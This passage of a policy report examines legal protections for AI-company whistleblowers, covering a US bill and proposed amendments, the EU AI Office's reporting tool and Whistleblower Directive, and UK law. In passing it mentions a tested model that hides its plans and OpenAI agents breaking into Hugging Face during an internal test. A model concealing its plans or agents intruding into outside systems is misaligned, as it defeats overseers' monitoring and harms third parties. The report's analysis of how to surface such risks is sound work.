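Daniel Kokotajlo's case supports them. Under the bill, OpenAI's exit agreement could not have stopped him from reporting a danger to Congress. But OpenAI threatened his shares because he would not sign the agreement, and he had not yet made any report, so it is doubtful that the threat would have counted as retaliation. A rule against the agreement itself would have covered the threat.

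His shares also illustrate a problem with the remedies. Double back pay is generous for someone who earns mostly salary, but AI companies pay much of their staff's compensation in equity, and courts disagree about when lost equity counts. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. An engineer who was out of work for a year would receive about $557,000 if a court doubled only her salary, and about $1.1 million if it doubled everything. If the company also cancelled $2 million of her vested equity, she would recover that only if the court treated it as a separate loss. Sayidali and colleagues suggest that one added sentence could settle how equity is treated.

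Many AI researchers hold visas that depend on their employer, so losing their job could also force them to leave the country. Someone on the common H-1B visa generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave, but the bill would not let them go to court until after 180 days. Gitau and colleagues propose letting such workers stay and work while their complaint is pending, for up to two years at a time. This would address the problem directly, but it would also bring immigration policy into the bill, which could lose it Republican votes.

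Gitau and colleagues' other proposals would make retaliation easier to prove and more expensive:

- If a company punished someone within 90 days of a protected report, the law would presume retaliation unless the company proved otherwise. California already has such a presumption for claims under section 1102.5.
- The Labor Department could fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide revenue for each violation. For a company with revenue of $5 billion, that is $50 million.
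- Individual managers who deliberately retaliated could go to prison.
- Employees could go public if official channels had failed or were futile, or if the danger was serious and imminent.

The fine would affect a large company's decisions most, because even $1.1 million is small compared with the cost of delaying a model. Public disclosure is harder to justify, because an employee would have to decide for herself whether official channels had failed. The Right to Warn signatories left the same difficulty unresolved.

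### Secrets, security and bad-faith claims

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI had little criticism of the bill, saying on Lawfare's *A Right to Warn* that "at most, it doesn't go far enough." Employers could still raise reasonable objections.

The first is about trade secrets. A company cannot easily protect an unpublished model design once an employee has sent it to any of the 535 members of Congress. Members have immunity for what they say in debate, so the company could not sue a member who read the design aloud on the House floor. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* acknowledges the tension but argues that the bill safeguards employers' legitimate interests. The bill protects reports to officials and to people inside the company, not to rivals or reporters, and Sarbanes-Oxley has allowed reports to individual members of Congress since 2002.

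The bill may not protect whistleblowers who disclose trade secrets about legal conduct. It covers only a "lawful act", and the existing trade secret immunity applies only to disclosures about suspected violations of law. If an employee gave a senator a document containing trade secrets about a dangerous but legal model, her company might be able to sue her over the document, then argue that her disclosure was unlawful and therefore not protected. Congress could remove the doubt by extending the immunity to every report the bill covers.

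A harder objection to answer is that reports could expose dangerous information. A report might describe an unrepaired flaw in a company's defences or explain how a model helps someone make a pathogen, and a congressional office may store it in an ordinary email account. But an attacker may find the flaw even if nobody reports it, and an employee can often describe a danger without explaining how to exploit it, as Saunders did when he told senators about OpenAI's weak security. The bill would be safer if it also named an office with secure systems and technical staff to receive the most sensitive reports. It leaves that choice to the employee, who may not know which agency can protect the material.

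Employers might also worry that an employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work could send his manager a safety warning in bad faith and later claim retaliation. Under the bill, he would need a reasonable belief in the danger, and the company could defeat his claim with clear records showing that it had already decided to dismiss him. The airline procedure also lets the Labor Department order someone who brings a frivolous or bad-faith complaint to pay up to $1,000 of the employer's legal fees, which is too little to deter anyone hoping for a large settlement. The low success rates are a better deterrent. The proposed 90-day presumption would make such tactics more attractive, because a warning sent just before a dismissal would put the burden on the employer from the start. Congress could make an exception for cases where the company had documented its complaint about the employee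 before he gave his warning.

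## The European Union's reporting channel

Since November 2025, safety staff have been able to report anonymously to the AI Office of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The office enforces the EU's AI Act (2024) against providers of general-purpose models, including American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Staff can report to it from any country, but whether the law protects them afterwards depends mostly on where they work and under what contract.

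### How the whistleblower tool works

The Commission opened its online whistleblower tool on Monday 24 November 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission encourages whistleblowers to report potential abuses of AI systems* (2025). A report goes through these steps:

1. The employee writes to the AI Office in any official EU language and can attach documents. She does not have to give her name.

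2. She gets access to a secure inbox. As the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains, she can use it to follow the progress of her report and answer the office's questions while staying anonymous.

3. The office confirms receipt within seven working days. Within 14 working days, it tells her whether it has the power to deal with the case.

4. It tells her what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, sets out these deadlines.

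The inbox matters because a test result is seldom clear on its own. An official who receives an alarming log will want to know how the team ran the test and whether anyone repeated it, and he can't ask the sender of an unsigned letter.

Three staff members receive all the reports and need the reporter's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties, according to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). AIWI, which had advised on the tool's policies, acknowledged that it could not verify these protections in practice. As with OpenAI's anonymous line, the details of a report could still identify the person who wrote it.

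The whistleblower tool is only for people with a professional connection to a provider, including current and former employees, self-employed collaborators, shareholders and board members, according to Commission guidance quoted in Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). Anyone else can use a separate complaint form, but must give their name. That form does not accept complaints about Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act, which contain the main duties of general-purpose model providers, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*. Businesses that build products on another company's model have their own channel for those complaints.

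### What staff may report

The office invites reports about practices that may breach the AI Act and about "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", in the wording AIWI quotes. An employee can therefore warn it about a dangerous activity that breaks no law, though the legal protection described below would not normally cover her.

The most important duties for frontier developers are in Article 55, which applies to the most capable general-purpose models. Providers must test these models, assess and reduce their systemic risks (large-scale dangers), report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

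The tester whose model hides its plans could report a breach of these duties. Her company must assess and reduce risks of this kind, so ignoring her finding may itself be a breach.

But the Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the European market. In a guide for whistleblowers, Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether the law protects reports about risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so an employee who had warned about such tests might not have known whether the law protected them.

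### What the AI Office can do with a report

Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since 2 August 2025, but Article 113 delayed fines for breaking those duties until 2 August 2026 (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 113*). Since then, the office has been able to demand documents and evaluate models itself, with access to their source code if necessary. The Commission can order a provider to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, that is up to $600 million, while California caps fines for breaking its AI transparency rules at $1 million per violation.

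The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends the AI Act to add detailed rules on the office's investigations, including on-site inspections. These rules cover AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, rather than the models inside them, so they may not help an official who wants to visit a laboratory and see how a company tested an unreleased model.

An employee's report can make the AI Office's power to demand documents much more useful. If one of the two OpenAI employees who warned executives about weak monitoring had also told the AI Office, the office could have requested their emails by date, as long as they were relevant to a duty under the Act. The Commission can fine a provider for an incomplete or misleading answer to such a request.

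No public inquiry is known to have begun with a report through the tool, and the Commission has not published how many reports it has received. The office has had its full powers for only a few months, and it might not disclose what prompted an inquiry, to protect the person who made the report. When the tool opened, AIWI noted that the office had not yet proved it could enforce the Act, and there is still no public case to judge it by.

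### Legal protection since August 2026

The Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), forbids employers to retaliate against people who report breaches of EU law in certain areas. Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, extends the directive to breaches of that Act. The extension took effect on 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. The Digital Omnibus did not change that date, but it postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

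Before August 2026, the Directive protected an employee who reported a breach of the AI Act only if the breach also fell into an area the Directive already covered, such as product safety or data protection. AIWI argued that the Directive had covered the AI Act from the start because the Act is itself a product safety law, but the Commission read the Directive more narrowly.

To report to an authority, the employee needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that it concerns a breach the Directive covers. She can report a reasonable suspicion, a breach that is very likely to happen, or an attempt to hide a breach. She does not have to tell her employer first. The same conditions apply to a report to an EU body such as the AI Office.

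In two situations, the Directive protects an employee who talks to the press or posts her findings online. In the first, she has already reported to an authority, and it has not taken appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. In the second, she reasonably believes that the public faces an imminent or manifest danger, that an authority would probably fail to deal with the breach, or that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation.

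The Right to Warn letter left open who decides when a process has failed. The Directive partly answers that question by setting a deadline. The employee must still judge whether an authority's action was "appropriate", without knowing whether a court would agree.

**The burden of proof.** An employee who sues has to show that she made a report and suffered some harm, such as dismissal. The court then presumes that the employer was retaliating, and the employer must prove that it had justified grounds. In California, she must also show that her report contributed to the dismissal before the burden shifts to the employer. The presumption is weaker for someone who reported anonymously, since the employer may be able to prove that it did not know who made the report.

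**Contracts.** A confidentiality agreement cannot make a whistleblower liable if she had reasonable grounds to believe that she needed to disclose the information to reveal the breach. She also cannot sign away her rights or agree in advance to arbitrate disputes. A clause like the one in OpenAI's old exit agreement would be no defence against a claim under the Directive. But the Directive preserves legal privilege, so a company that routes sensitive research through its lawyers, as former Meta researchers alleged that Meta did, can still keep the lawyers' advice secret.

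The Directive covers more people than California's law does, including contractors, job applicants and former staff. It also covers someone who learns through her work of a breach at another organisation. An employee of an outside evaluator who works in the EU could therefore report a developer whose model she had tested. The evaluator itself also has some protection, because the Directive counts the early cancellation of a contract as retaliation. Telling an evaluator such as METR about a breach does not count as reporting it to an authority.

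### Gaps in national law

A directive does not usually give an employee rights against a private employer directly. Each of the EU's 27 countries has to pass its own law, and most were late and made mistakes. In the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)269* (2024), a review of these laws, officials found several problems that could affect AI staff:

- Several countries had left out EU laws that came within the Directive's scope after 2019.
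- Some did not explicitly protect people who report to EU institutions.
- Several wrongly made employees report to their company first, or allowed direct reports to an authority only in special circumstances.
- Several had weakened the reversed burden of proof, for example by making the employee produce initial evidence of retaliation.

Some countries may have corrected their laws since then. But as of April 2026, no country's law fully complied with the Directive, according to Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026), and the Commission had taken no enforcement action over the content of these laws. Koivula and Koch therefore expected employees to get the strongest protection by reporting to a national authority, which can pass the case on to the AI Office.

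### The same report from San Francisco and Dublin

Suppose an American developer releases a model in Europe after skipping a safety test that Article 55 requires. Two team members notice. One works in San Francisco under a Californian contract, and the other works in Dublin for the company's Irish subsidiary. Both send the same evidence to the AI Office.

| | Researcher in San Francisco | Researcher in Dublin |
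|---|---|---|
| Can use the tool anonymously? | Yes | Yes |
| Protection from dismissal under EU rules? | No | Yes, through Irish law |
| Who has to prove the reason for a dismissal? | No EU presumption in his favour | The employer |
| Can the company enforce a confidentiality agreement? | Possibly | Not if she reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary |
| Financial reward? | None from the EU | None |

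The researcher in San Francisco relies mainly on the AI Office's promise of confidentiality. If his employer identifies him, Californian law may not protect this report either. SB 53 covers reports to the state attorney general or a federal authority, not to a foreign one. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code covers reports of breaches of American law, so he would have to show that the company had also broken a state or federal rule. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets applies only to reports to American officials and lawyers.

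He can improve his position by sending the same evidence to California's attorney general, since skipping a test may also violate the safety framework that the company must publish under SB 53. The company could still claim that it dismissed him only for writing to Brussels. AIWI suggests that he may also qualify for Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) whistleblower protection if the company misled its shareholders, but he would have to report to the SEC separately. AIWI advises staff to see a lawyer before they use the EU tool.

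His colleague in Dublin is much safer, but her position is not certain. Irish law allows reports to EU institutions about breaches within the Directive's scope. The Directive lists the EU laws it covers, and the AI Act had not amended the Directive by the end of 2024. An employer could argue that the breach is outside the Irish statute until Ireland's parliament legislates otherwise. Her lawyers would answer that Article 87 covers it, and they would probably win, because the AI Act is a regulation and applies in every EU country without a national law. No court is known to have decided the point.

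She could avoid the argument by also reporting to Ireland's Protected Disclosures Commissioner, because Irish law separately protects reports to the proper Irish authorities about breaches of almost any legal obligation. When Koivula and Koch wrote their guide in 2025, Ireland had not yet named a specific body to receive reports about AI, but the commissioner can pass a report on to the right authority.

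Her equity may be harder to protect than her job. An Irish tribunal can deal with a dismissal by the Irish subsidiary. The Directive also forbids the kind of financial loss she would suffer if the American parent company cancelled her equity, but she may have to pursue a company in another country under a share plan governed by American law.

Many employees' situations are less clear than these two. Koivula and Koch think the Directive covers both people who work in the EU under a foreign contract and people who work elsewhere under an EU contract. AIWI mentions only contracts under EU law. A Californian employee on a six-month posting to Dublin would want a lawyer's opinion before reporting anything.

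### The code of practice and retaliation

The EU also has a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

The safety chapter commits signatories to promoting a healthy attitude to risk among their staff. Its examples of this include reminding staff of the company's whistleblowing policy every year and not retaliating against a worker who gives authorities information about systemic risks that she reasonably believes to be true. A draft from March 2025 contained a separate commitment not to retaliate. The final wording is weaker because a company could argue that it promised a healthy culture overall, not each item on a list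 of examples.

Even a firm promise in the code would be hard for a dismissed employee to enforce. Signing is voluntary, and the European Union acknowledges in the Digital Omnibus that such codes have "limited legal effect". The AI Office could treat retaliation as a sign that a company was not following the code, and then ask it to prove by other means that it complies with the Act. The passage on retaliation is not limited to staff with European contracts, so this could help the researcher in San Francisco by putting pressure on his employer, though it would not get him his job back.

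### The United Kingdom

The Directive no longer applies in the United Kingdom, where many of Google DeepMind's staff work. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, workers there can report lawbreaking or a danger to anyone's health or safety if they reasonably believe that doing so is in the public interest, so a report about a dangerous but lawful model can qualify. They can tell their employer, a lawyer or a "prescribed person", meaning a person or body that the government has officially listed for a particular subject. The list includes the Information Commissioner for data protection, the Health and Safety Executive for dangers from work activities, and Members of Parliament for the subjects that the other bodies cover. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, does not appear to be on it. A worker who takes a finding to the Institute without her employer's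 permission has to meet much the same conditions as if she had gone to a newspaper. She must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, not be acting for personal gain, and have been reasonable in going outside the usual routes. Unless the matter is exceptionally serious, she must also have raised it already with her employer or a prescribed person, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence.
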